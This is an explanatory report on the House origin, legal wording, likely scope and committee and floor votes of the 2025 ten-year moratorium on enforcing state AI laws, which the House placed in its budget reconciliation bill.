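# The House origin of the 2025 ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

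## How did a ban on enforcing state AI laws get into a budget bill?

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have barred states and localities from enforcing laws regulating artificial intelligence for ten years. The Senate removed the ban before the bill became law on July 4.

The ban was section 43201(c) of the House bill, under the heading "Moratorium". It came from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, chaired by Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican. On its own, the ban neither raised money nor cut spending. It was in a budget bill partly because of Senate procedure and partly because Republicans in both chambers had, by the spring of 2025, taken up an idea that a think-tank analyst had suggested a year earlier.

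### Reconciliation, the Byrd rule and preemption

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, so an ordinary bill to stop state AI laws would have needed at least seven Democrats (Inside Global Tech, 2025). A reconciliation bill can pass the Senate by simple majority. To produce one, Congress adopts a budget resolution instructing its committees to change the laws under their jurisdiction to raise or lower the deficit by set amounts. The Budget Committee then combines the committees' texts into one bill.

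Energy and Commerce had the largest savings target of any House committee. It was instructed to "reduce the deficit by not less than $880,000,000,000" over fiscal years 2025 to 2034, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025* (2025), a memo majority staff sent members before the markup (the meeting at which a committee debates, amends and votes on a text). The committee was writing a budget text because of that instruction, but the moratorium contributed nothing to the $880 billion. In a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *A Common Sense Budget Reconciliation Bill*, Guthrie (2025) listed Medicaid changes, unspent climate money and $88 billion from auctions of radio spectrum as sources of savings. The bill was an attractive place to put other measures because it had to pass and could do so without Democratic votes. According to Axios' *What's inside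 the House E&C reconciliation text on tech* (2025), the committee's text carried AI, spectrum and government-IT priorities that Congress normally finds hard to pass as standalone bills.

Under the Senate's Byrd rule, senators can object to any provision of a reconciliation bill that is extraneous to the budget. *Policy analysis*, by Cobun Zweifel-Keegan for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the rule also covers provisions whose budget effects are "merely incidental" to their policy aims. The Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions break the rule, and those drop out while the rest of the bill proceeds. The House has no equivalent rule, so its committee could approve whatever it had the votes for, but anyone who wanted the moratorium to become law had to draft it to satisfy the Byrd rule.

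Under the Supremacy Clause, valid federal law preempts, or displaces, state law that conflicts with it. Congress usually preempts state rules by writing a federal rule to replace them, but section 43201 contained no such rule for AI companies. Zweifel-Keegan read the moratorium as a fallback for a Congress that could not agree on its own AI rules, and thought it might be easier to defend on federalism grounds than full preemption.

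Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, was more skeptical. He told Bracy, in *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, that federal moratoriums are rare and have usually covered narrow technologies that federal agencies already regulate, such as commercial drones. He also saw a conflict with *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. The Court reasoned that Congress may regulate private conduct but may not give orders to state legislatures. The House clause was similar in form, since it restricted states without setting a federal standard for anyone else. Congress never enacted the clause, so no court has ruled on whether it conflicts with *Murphy*.

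### The "learning period"

Supporters of the moratorium often cited as a precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access or online transactions, at first for three years. Congress kept renewing the act and made it permanent in 2016. Its admirers believed it showed that a young industry grows faster when the federal government temporarily restrains the states.

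Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applied the idea to AI. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) traced the proposal to a May 2024 piece in which Thierer counted more than 700 federal and state AI bills and urged Congress to adopt a "learning period" moratorium, citing the 1998 act. His 2024 version would have limited burdensome new federal AI mandates as well as state and local laws, whereas the House text restrained only the states. In May 2025 Thierer was still describing a moratorium on new state enactments that would leave existing law in force, but the House text barred enforcement of both existing and future AI-specific state laws.

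The tax precedent is also weaker than its advocates suggest. Both measures rest on Congress's power over interstate commerce, but Zweifel-Keegan noted that a tax on an online sale burdens commerce almost by definition, while a state AI rule's link to commerce is "almost certainly more attenuated". The moratorium was broader too, covering most kinds of AI-specific requirement a state might impose, while the 1998 act covered only taxes.

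Congress had looked at preemption in the meantime. The bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published its report in December 2024. An excerpt from the report's chapter "Federal Preemption of State Law" appears in the record of a June 2025 House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, *AI in the Everyday* (2025). The chapter described preemption as a tool with benefits and drawbacks. It recommended studying the federal and state rules that already applied to AI, a much smaller step than a ten-year halt to state enforcement.

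In March 2025, OpenAI and Google also each asked for federal relief from state AI laws when the White House called for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. R Street had meanwhile proposed the learning period directly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, in comments on the committee's request for information about privacy and security legislation.

In the week before the markup, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea in public at a hearing with four technology executives, titled "Winning the AI Race". In an opening statement, Cruz credited a "ten-year internet tax moratorium" with the boom of the late 1990s, although the 1998 act initially ran for three years. About three hours later, by Hendrix's account, Cruz asked the witnesses whether they would back a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not issue comprehensive AI rules, or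 else federal preemption of some kind. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "I'm not sure what a 10-year learning period means," and then favored a single federal approach with a light touch. The executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave agreed. Altman's answer fits federal preemption better than a learning period, so the exchange is weak evidence that the companies wanted this kind of moratorium.

The origin of the ten-year figure is hard to determine. It matches Cruz's version of the tax precedent but not the original act. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had signed the country's first broad state AI law and supported the moratorium in principle, but he preferred two to four years.

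### Guthrie, Obernolte and the drafting

Guthrie's committee published the text on Sunday, May 11, days after Cruz's hearing. Zweifel-Keegan concluded that lawmakers "have been coordinating across chambers". The timing is consistent with that, and Cruz said on May 14 that discussions with House Republicans were ongoing, but neither fact shows who had the idea first. The electronic file of the text carries two dates, May 1 and May 11. The earlier date may mean that a draft existed before the hearing, but it could just as well belong to the spectrum provisions in the same file.

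Some coverage treats the provision as Guthrie's own. S&P Global described the spectrum and AI money as Guthrie's "proposed addition" to the budget bill. The attribution is easy to make because the space for a sponsor's name is blank in the committee print that members took up, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Title IV—Energy and Commerce, Subtitle C—Communications* (2025). Guthrie released that print. He also presided over the markup on May 13 and 14, according to the official action sheet in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025).

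Chairman Guthrie gave a different account, telling Privacy Daily on May 14 that the moratorium language originated with Obernolte and members of the AI Task Force (*House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*). During the markup, he had argued for the moratorium's goal of a single set of rules for the country, saying "We know we have to have a national standard" while conceding that Congress did not yet have one.

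Guthrie's op-ed, published the day the text came out, mentioned "resources to modernize federal information-technology systems" but not state AI laws. Guthrie can be called the moratorium's sponsor in committee, because as chairman he put it before the members, defended it and brought it to a vote, but the record doesn't show that he wrote it.

Obernolte is the best-documented source of the language, but the evidence is thin, consisting mainly of Guthrie's remark and Obernolte's lead role in defending the provision at the markup. Guthrie did not name the other Task Force members, and it is not known whether any of them were Democrats, who wrote the text, or whether R Street or a company supplied any of it. The Task Force connection is not evidence of a bipartisan endorsement. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat on Energy and Commerce, complained at the markup that Congress had enacted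 none of the Task Force's proposals and that a moratorium would ensure further inaction.

### Why the bar came with $500 million

The moratorium was in subsection (c) of Section 43201, after two subsections on federal spending. Subsection (a) gave the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until September 30, 2035, to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI and other automation. Subsection (b) required the department to spend the money on replacing old business systems, adopting AI models that make its work more efficient, and improving cybersecurity.

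According to Zweifel-Keegan, "It is not by accident" that the moratorium sat inside a spending provision. The implied argument is that Commerce would buy AI products on the open market, and differing state laws would slow the spread of those products or make them more expensive. Halting the state laws would therefore help the department get what Congress was paying for, so the moratorium would count as a condition of the spending. Zweifel-Keegan expected critics to find this argument contrived.

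The Energy and Commerce Committee's official explanation did not argue that the ban belonged in a budget bill. The House Budget Committee's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), the draft report on the whole bill, describes that committee's job as binding the submissions together "without substantive revision", which left the committees that wrote them to justify them. Hill Heat's *Energy and Commerce Markup of 2025 Budget Reconciliation Omnibus* (2025) reproduces a section-by-section overview prepared by Energy and Commerce staff. The entry for section 43201 paraphrases the appropriation, the permitted uses and the bar on enforcement in turn, but gives no reason for combining them.

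Guthrie and Obernolte both justified the moratorium as protection for the $500 million investment. Guthrie called it a guardrail "to protect the integrity of this project" in remarks to Politico, relayed in the IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. Obernolte told the markup that it was needed to "safeguard" the money. *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), an unsigned summary of the meeting, gives a fuller version of the argument, in which the provision's primary purpose was to fund AI that would streamline government operations, and the moratorium kept a multitude of state rules from burdening that work. Obernolte added that "no one wants this to go on for ten years" and that the moratorium would last only until Congress passed a preemptive law of its own. The committee print has no clause ending the moratorium early, so a later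 Congress would have had to pass a new law to end it.

The appropriation and the moratorium would have run for almost the same period, from mid-2025 to some point in 2035, which supports Obernolte's account. Otherwise the text does little to connect them. The moratorium would have applied even if Commerce spent none of the money, and it covered state laws on AI products that the department would never buy. States have very limited power to regulate the federal government's own operations, so the argument had to be that state laws would hinder the department's suppliers. Neither Guthrie nor Obernolte is on record naming a state law that did so.

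Ben Winters, a former Justice Department official who opposed the moratorium, predicted in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025) that Republicans would call limits on state regulation essential to carrying out the $500 million plan. He thought the Byrd rule would probably stop them anyway. The National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body, had already written to the committee that the provision broke the rule. Lawyers at Inside Global Tech explained that a moratorium on state rules does not bear directly on federal spending or savings, so the parliamentarian could find any budget effect merely incidental.

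Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general of Colorado, told an IAPP conference that the provision was "very narrowly tailored to get around any objections" and had a decent chance of becoming law. Obernolte's claim about the primary purpose also addressed the Byrd rule's test. The claim is at least arguable for section 43201 as a whole, because the section opens with an appropriation. But senators can use the Byrd rule to strike a single subsection, and subsection (c) had no identifiable budget effect when read without the appropriation.

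## What would the text have stopped states from doing?

Under the core sentence of the moratorium, in the bill that the House Budget Committee assembled and the House passed, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce", for ten years from enactment, any of its own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. A list of exceptions and four definitions followed. The sentence plainly covered laws written for AI. It is much harder to say how much ordinary state law on discrimination, fraud or privacy it would also have suspended, and lawyers who read it in May and June 2025 came to opposite conclusions.

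### Whom the clause bound, and for how long

The clause would have bound states and their subdivisions, such as counties, cities and school boards. Section 43201 did not define "State", so it was unclear whether the clause covered the District of Columbia and the territories. The Center for American Progress (2025), in *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts*, objected that no federal standard would replace the state rules. The bill set no penalty for a state that kept enforcing its laws, so the remedy would have been a lawsuit. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary on a later Senate draft, expected that any company or person facing state enforcement could sue to stop it.

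The text mentioned only enforcement, so states could have kept passing AI laws but could not have enforced them or those already on the books. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a question-and-answer guide from R Street, described the moratorium more broadly, as stopping states from "making or enforcing" AI-specific rules.

If the moratorium had become law with the rest of the bill on July 4, 2025, it would have ended in July 2035. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) raised the question of whether states could then have investigated breaches from the moratorium years, or whether liability would have begun only after the moratorium ended. The bill's text does not settle this, so a cautious company might have kept complying with state law throughout.

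It is also unclear whether "enforce" included private lawsuits. In *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, a clause-by-clause critique, the civil rights lawyer Brody (2025) argued that it did, because a state court hearing a private dispute is exercising state power. Brody relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court applied constitutional limits to a libel suit between private parties. The analogy is imperfect, since *Sullivan* was about what the Constitution permits, not what Congress meant by a word. But the exceptions mention "civil liability" as a kind of requirement that could bring a law under the moratorium, so the drafters probably had some lawsuits in mind. Frazier and Thierer thought courts could still hear claims under existing statutes such as consumer protection laws. A private state-law suit in federal court is even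 harder to fit into the clause, since a federal court is not a "State".

### The four definitions

The bill took its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute, codified at 15 U.S.C. 9401. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, to meet objectives set by people. Such a system perceives its environment, turns those perceptions into a model through automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options.

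The bill defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a software component that implements AI and uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. It defined an "artificial intelligence system" as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. Both definitions follow President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI almost word for word, so DLA Piper's description of the bill's terms as a departure from those the Biden administration favored is hard to accept for these two.

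The fourth definition, "automated decision system," was the broadest because software that used only statistical modeling or data analytics could meet it without being AI. It covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issued a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to "materially influence or replace" a human decision.

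New York City (2021) had used nearly the same words in Local Law 144, which requires employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring and promotion tools. The city's definition has the same four sources and the same three examples of an output (a score, a classification or a recommendation). But it is much narrower. It covers only employment decisions, excludes tools such as calculators, spreadsheets, databases and junk email filters, and requires the tool to "substantially assist or replace" someone's discretion. *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

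The House definition had none of these limits. It applied to decisions of every kind, and "materially influence" is a low standard. Brody thought any contributing factor would meet it. His conclusion that the term meant "any meaningful use of a computer" goes too far, because a word processor does not normally issue a score or recommendation that influences a decision, and a court could read "data analytics" in light of the more technical terms beside it. But even a narrower reading covers a lot of software that businesses have used for decades.

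### How the wording changed before the floor vote

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), dated May 11, differed from the House-passed text in several places.

| | Committee print | House-passed text |
|---|---|---|
| What a barred law does | "regulating" | "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" |
| Whose law | any law or regulation | a law "of that State or a political subdivision thereof" |
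| Link to commerce | none | systems "entered into interstate commerce" |
| Criminal penalties | no exemption | exempt |
| "AI system" includes | data system, software, hardware, application, tool, utility | data system, hardware, tool, utility |
| Laws that help AI | two separate conditions | one condition, met in either of two ways |
| Commerce Department funds last until | September 30, 2035 | September 30, 2034 |

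Nearly all of these changes first appeared in Rules Committee Print 119-3, a revised version of the whole bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comparative Print*, a computer-generated comparison of that version with the earlier one, marks each of them except the words "of that State or a political subdivision thereof". Jodey Arrington of Texas, the Budget Committee chairman, added those words in a further amendment. House Report 119-113, the House Rules Committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 1)* (2025), prints the amendment and summarizes it as technical and conforming changes to clarify references and meet Senate procedural requirements.

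Arrington's words narrowed the moratorium. Without them, a state could not have enforced "any law or regulation" limiting AI, which on its face included federal law. State attorneys general can sue under some federal statutes, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, and the amendment kept those cases outside the moratorium. If a court's judgment counts as enforcement, the amendment also left out cases in which a state court applies another state's law, because the court would not be enforcing a law "of that State".

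An Energy and Commerce spokesperson told the IAPP that the updates followed consultation with consumer protection groups. The spokesperson said they were important for enforcement against child sexual abuse material and for keeping criminal penalties for AI abuses at full strength. That explains the criminal exemption, but it doesn't obviously explain the commerce phrase or the deletion of "software" and "application".

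The deletion probably changed little, since "tool" and "utility" stayed in and the definition of an AI model still began with software. The commerce phrase may have mattered in marginal cases. Brody thought it was a weak limit, because the Supreme Court lets Congress regulate even in-state activity that substantially affects interstate commerce. But "entered into" could be narrower than that, so the moratorium might not have covered a tool that a local business built and used only for itself. Under the new end date, the $500 million would have expired about nine months before the moratorium did, which slightly weakens Obernolte's claim that the moratorium was there to protect the spending.

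### The rule of construction

The exceptions were in a paragraph headed "Rule of construction". Its first part protected a law that met these conditions:

1. The law's "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or ease its deployment, or else to streamline procedures such as permitting and procurement in a way that helps people adopt it.
2. The law put no substantive requirement on AI, for instance on design, data handling, documentation or civil liability. There were two exceptions to this: requirements imposed under federal law, and requirements of a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems in the same manner.
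3. Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

The word "and" joined the second and third conditions, and Brody read it literally, so that a law had to pass all three. A ban on discrimination in hiring might pass the second, because it treats software like any other method of choosing staff. It would fail the first, because no legislature passed it to help AI. On this reading, the exception for generally applicable laws would have saved almost none of them. Brody added that practically nothing could satisfy the first two conditions together. That is an overstatement, because a state law that only repealed a licensing requirement for AI products would meet all three.

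Most published readings treated the conditions as separate exceptions, any one of which was enough. Frazier and Thierer listed them that way, as did MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* and the IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*. Under that reading, a state could have banned AI chatbots outright and still met the third condition by charging no fee. Brody also saw this problem and concluded that changing "and" to "or" would not repair the paragraph.

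A sensible rule would have required the third condition and either the first or the second. Arnold and Bullock noticed that a later Senate draft rearranged the paragraphs, probably to make that clear. However, the Senate's change is poor evidence of what the House meant.

The House's revisions give Brody some support. The committee print had put "remove legal impediments" and "streamline" in separate conditions, so that, read literally, a law needed both as its primary purpose. The rewrite merged them with an "or" and put another "or" before the new criminal exemption, but kept the "and" before the condition on fees. A court could infer from these edits that the remaining "and" was deliberate. But the literal reading gives the reference to generally applicable laws almost no effect, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless.

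Frazier and Thierer argued that general laws needed no exception because they never "regulated" AI. They wrote that the moratorium covered only laws that specifically target AI. Obernolte said much the same at a House hearing the day before the floor vote. If states' laws on fraud and deception did not single out AI, he said, "the states will be free to do that."

But the word "specifically" is not in the bill. Brody argued that "otherwise regulating" covers every form of regulation, and that a general law regulates an AI system whenever a state applies it to one. The second condition supports this reading, since Congress would hardly need to exempt general laws that the moratorium did not cover, though the exemption may have been there only for reassurance, as rules of construction often are. Frazier and Thierer conceded that the scope of "regulating" was a key question. They hoped that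 courts would resolve doubts through the presumption against preemption, under which judges assume that Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers unless it clearly said so. They also acknowledged a debate over whether the presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court declined to apply it in such a case.

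Other commentators mostly expected general laws to survive, with varying confidence. Baker McKenzie wrote in *U.S. House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee Proposes Ban* that the proposal "appears to exempt" technology-neutral civil rights and consumer protection laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told The Markup that one exception could reasonably be read to protect state privacy laws, but that relying on courts to agree would be risky. A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* said it was "absolutely unclear how far it extends".

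Some of the disagreement came from misreading the text. The Cato Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which defends this kind of moratorium, claims that the proposals affect a law only if its "primary purpose" is to regulate AI. In the House bill, that phrase appeared only in the exception for laws that help AI. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, quoted the same phrase as if it described the moratorium's purpose.

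Courts would probably have read the moratorium as leaving ordinary civil rights and consumer statutes in force. A literal reading would have suspended a large part of state civil law because of one conjunction, and it would have contradicted what the provision's main defender said it meant. That reading was still plausible enough for defendants to raise in case after case. Brody estimated that courts would take five to ten years to settle the scope of the ten-year moratorium.

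A court that accepted the exception would still have had to decide which laws are "generally applicable", a term the bill did not define. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found very little agreement among experts on the term's meaning and no case law that clarified it much. Bullock gives Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans unauthorized copying of a performer's voice by any technology, as a hard case. The act does not single out AI, but Tennessee passed it in 2024 because AI had made such copying easy.

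### Five laws put to the test

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the clearest example of a law the moratorium would have blocked. It would have imposed duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) gives jobs, health care, education and housing as examples of the decisions it covered. The act singled out AI, imposed substantive requirements and carried no criminal penalty. Colorado's only defense would have been that the condition on fees was an exception in its own right and that the act charged no fees. The same argument would have saved an outright ban on chatbots, so a court would probably have rejected it. The act had not yet taken effect in July 2025, and the moratorium would have blocked its enforcement until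 2035.

Colorado then replaced the act with a lighter law, which Governor Polis signed on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026). The House text would have blocked this law too. The new law requires documentation and transparency when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), and the House used the same two words to define an automated decision system.

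Section 43201 would also have preempted New York City's Local Law 144. The city is a political subdivision of a state, the tools the law regulates fit the House definition almost perfectly, and the required bias audit is a substantive requirement that employers using other methods do not face. A July 2025 New York Law Journal article included state and local laws meant to reduce bias among those the section would have preempted.

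A law against deepfakes is more complicated. Suppose a state makes it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake of a real person and also lets the victim sue for damages. Prosecutors could still have brought charges, because the House-passed text exempted any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". The victim might not have been able to sue. If the right to sue was in a separate section with no criminal penalty, the exemption would not have covered it. If one provision created both the crime and the right to sue, the victim could have argued that the whole provision was exempt, and the defendant could have replied that "to the extent" protected only the criminal part. Brody expected victims to lose their civil remedies.

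The exemption set no minimum penalty and applied to future laws as well as existing ones, so a state could have kept an AI rule in force by making violations a misdemeanor. This would have given legislatures that wanted to regulate AI a perverse incentive to choose criminal penalties over civil ones.

Whether a state could have applied a general ban on hiring discrimination to a company's résumé-screening software depends on how the disputed rule of construction is read. The ban survives if general laws do not "regulate" AI, or if meeting the second condition is enough by itself. It fails if general laws do regulate AI and the "and" joining the conditions means that a law must meet all of them. The second condition is also hard to apply, because it requires a law to treat AI the same as comparable systems that are neither AI nor automated decision systems. Automated decision systems include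 statistical models and data analytics, so it is hard to name a résumé screener to compare with, and a human recruiter is not obviously a "system".

The last case involves no AI in the everyday sense. A lender runs a regression on its past loans to find how much weight to give income, debt and missed payments in predicting default, and uses those weights to score new applicants. The formula is an automated decision system because it comes from statistical modeling and produces a score that influences the lender's decision. A state law restricting what may go into credit scores would therefore have limited a covered system, although federal credit law would still have applied. The argument that the moratorium left general laws alone is weaker here, because a law about credit scores targets the kind of system the bill names. Frazier and Thierer missed this point when they advised states worried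 about biased lending to avoid AI-specific laws and instead strengthen their discrimination rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending", which is very nearly the category that the House text would have barred states from regulating.

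## How did it pass the committee and the House?

The House passed the moratorium on May 22, 2025, eleven days after its text was published. Democrats forced one vote in the Energy and Commerce Committee on removing it, and one in the Rules Committee on whether the House could consider removing it. They lost both, and the full House never voted on the moratorium separately.

### The markup of May 13 and 14

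The Energy and Commerce Committee began meeting at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, May 13, and finished at 4:17 p.m. on Wednesday. It divided its part of the budget bill into four subtitles, on energy, environment, communications and health, and voted on each separately. The moratorium was in the communications subtitle, along with the spectrum auctions.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to strike the moratorium, which failed 24 to 29. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's action sheet shows that amendments to the same subtitle by two other Democrats, Yvette Clarke of New York and Jennifer McClellan of Virginia, failed by the same count. The sheet lists those two amendments only by sponsor and file number, so it doesn't show whether they concerned the moratorium.

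The committee then approved the communications subtitle 29 to 24 without amendment, early on Wednesday according to Hendrix, so the moratorium left the committee with the wording Guthrie had released. Pallone next moved to recess until 9 a.m., and the motion failed 24 to 29. The committee had 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats, so all these totals fit a party-line split with one Republican absent.

The 30 to 24 vote that some reports give for the moratorium was the committee's vote on the health subtitle, which came last, on Wednesday afternoon. Health also took up far more of the meeting. Democrats offered 21 amendments to that subtitle and only three to the communications subtitle.

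### Two votes in the Budget Committee

Because the Budget Committee could not revise what the other committees sent it, its members could only accept or reject the whole package.

On Friday, May 16, the House Budget Committee rejected the bill, 16 to 21. Four Republicans voted no with the Democrats: Chip Roy of Texas, Ralph Norman of South Carolina, Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma and Andrew Clyde of Georgia. A fifth, Lloyd Smucker of Pennsylvania, supported the bill but switched to no, because only a member on the winning side could ask the committee to reconsider. On Sunday night, May 18, the four holdouts voted "present" and the bill advanced, 17 to 16.

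AI does not appear to have played a part in either vote. The holdouts publicly objected to the deficit, the late start of new Medicaid work requirements and the slow repeal of clean-energy tax credits. The moratorium was one part of the bill that failed on May 16 and advanced on May 18.

### Record vote 86 and the closed rule

Before the House takes up a major bill, its Rules Committee proposes a resolution, called a rule, that sets the terms of debate and determines which amendments members may offer. The committee met on H.R. 1 at 1 a.m. on Wednesday, May 21. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had submitted an amendment to remove the moratorium, and Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the committee, moved to allow a floor vote on her amendment.

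The motion failed 4 to 8, with all four Democrats voting for it and eight of the nine Republicans voting against it. The House Rules Committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R.1) to Provide for Reconciliation* (2025), the report that accompanied the rule, lists this as record vote 86. If the motion had passed, the moratorium would still have been in the bill, but all House members would have had to take a position on it.

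The vote is weak evidence of what those eight Republicans thought about AI. Rivas's amendment was the seventeenth in a long series of Democratic motions, on subjects from insulin prices to gun silencers, and nearly all of them failed by the same 4 to 8 vote. Roy, the Republican who did not vote on it, also missed the votes just before and after. In a statement for the floor debate, André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, said the committee had rejected 547 Democratic amendments.

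At least one other rejected amendment concerned AI. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 1* (2025) page lists a proposal by Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, to ensure that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had enough money to police unfair, deceptive or abusive uses of AI in consumer finance. The bill cut the bureau's funding, so Foster was trying to protect federal enforcement in an area where the moratorium would have restricted the states.

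The committee approved the rule 8 to 4. The rule was closed, so members could not offer amendments on the floor. It also provided that the revised text of the bill, including Arrington's late changes, "shall be considered as adopted". The House therefore accepted the moratorium's new wording when it adopted the rule, without a separate vote on the wording.

The rule also waived all points of order, which are objections that a bill breaks House procedures. One waiver covered the requirement that a committee report be available for 72 hours before the House considers the bill. Another covered the ban on appropriations from committees without jurisdiction over them, which may have mattered for section 43201 because its first subsection appropriated $500 million.

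A third waiver covered section 425 of the Congressional Budget Act, which lets members object to a bill that raises the direct costs of federal mandates on states and localities by more than $50 million, adjusted for inflation, without funding them. The moratorium looks like a federal mandate, since it would have restricted what states could do, and the Congressional Budget Office usually counts preemption of state law as a mandate. But the objection depends on cost, and a state spends little by ceasing to enforce a law. The House Rules Committee did not tie the waiver to any particular provision, so the waiver is not evidence that the budget office had listed the moratorium as a mandate or that anyone expected it to be expensive.

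Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called up the rule at 11:50 p.m. on May 21, minutes after filing the committee's report. McGovern immediately objected, but on the ground that the bill contained earmarks, according to the Congressional Record (2025). After midnight the House voted 213 to 211 to end debate on the rule, then adopted it 217 to 212. The vote to end debate was the last realistic chance to get a floor vote on Rivas's amendment, because if it had failed, opponents could have tried to rewrite the rule.

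### The debate before dawn

General debate on the bill began shortly before 3 a.m. on May 22. The rule allowed two hours of debate, split between the Budget Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. Energy and Commerce controlled none of the time, so its members could speak only when someone from those committees yielded them time.

Brendan Boyle of Pennsylvania, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, was the only speaker to bring up the moratorium in the general debate. At about 3:45 a.m., he described it as a "deeply troubling provision hidden in this bill" and said that AI needed strong guardrails. He spent a few sentences on AI, and no Republican defended the moratorium. The next Democrat spoke about health insurance and food assistance, and Arrington, who was managing the Republican side, responded on work requirements for food stamps.

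About half an hour earlier, Chairman Guthrie had said that the Energy and Commerce title "promotes American innovation", then spent nearly all of his two-minute speech on Medicaid. Pallone, who had tried to strike the moratorium in committee, also used two minutes on health care. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, who had no such time limit, spoke for more than half an hour. He said there were over a hundred further reasons to oppose the bill and named several, including its effects on gun safety and climate policy, but AI was not among those he named.

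Clyde told the House that he had requested the bill's repeal of a tax on gun silencers ("It was me. I asked."), but nobody similarly claimed to have requested the AI provision.

Boyle exaggerated when he called the provision "hidden." The text had been public since May 11, Bracy had described it for privacy professionals before the markup, and two committees had voted on attempts to strike it. But it was a short passage in a bill of more than 1,000 pages, and the floor debate covered it only at about 3:45 a.m.

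Democrats had one more procedural move, a motion to send the bill back to the Budget Committee. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts offered it and entered the changes Democrats wanted into the record. Those changes would have removed the health subtitle, most of the food-assistance cuts and some tax provisions, but kept the communications subtitle, which contained the moratorium. The motion failed, 212 to 216.

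### What 215 to 214 measured

The House passed the bill at 6:54 a.m. on May 22 by 215 to 214. The Congressional Record prints the vote under May 21 because the House had not adjourned overnight. All 212 Democrats who voted opposed the bill, as did two Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio. Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican, voted "present". Two other Republicans, Andrew Garbarino of New York and David Schweikert of Arizona, did not vote, though Schweikert said afterward that he would have voted yes.

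The law firm Hogan Lovells told clients in *U.S. House of Representatives passes proposal to prohibit enforcement of state AI* (2025) that the House had "voted to pass a 10-year moratorium". Hendrix and Lima-Strong's article (2025) was headlined *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, although it explained that the vote was on a budget bill. The shorthand is accurate about what the House passed, but it makes the vote total look like a count of members for and against the moratorium.

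Members cast a single vote on the whole bill, which also covered taxes, Medicaid, food assistance and border security. A Republican who disliked the moratorium but wanted the tax cuts couldn't vote on them separately, and a Democrat who favored a pause on state AI laws would have had to accept the Medicaid cuts to support it. The two Republican no votes reveal little about members' views on AI, since Massie and Davidson had objected to the bill's effect on the deficit. The vote on Pallone's amendment is a better measure because it concerned the moratorium alone, but only 53 members voted, and they appear to have followed party lines.

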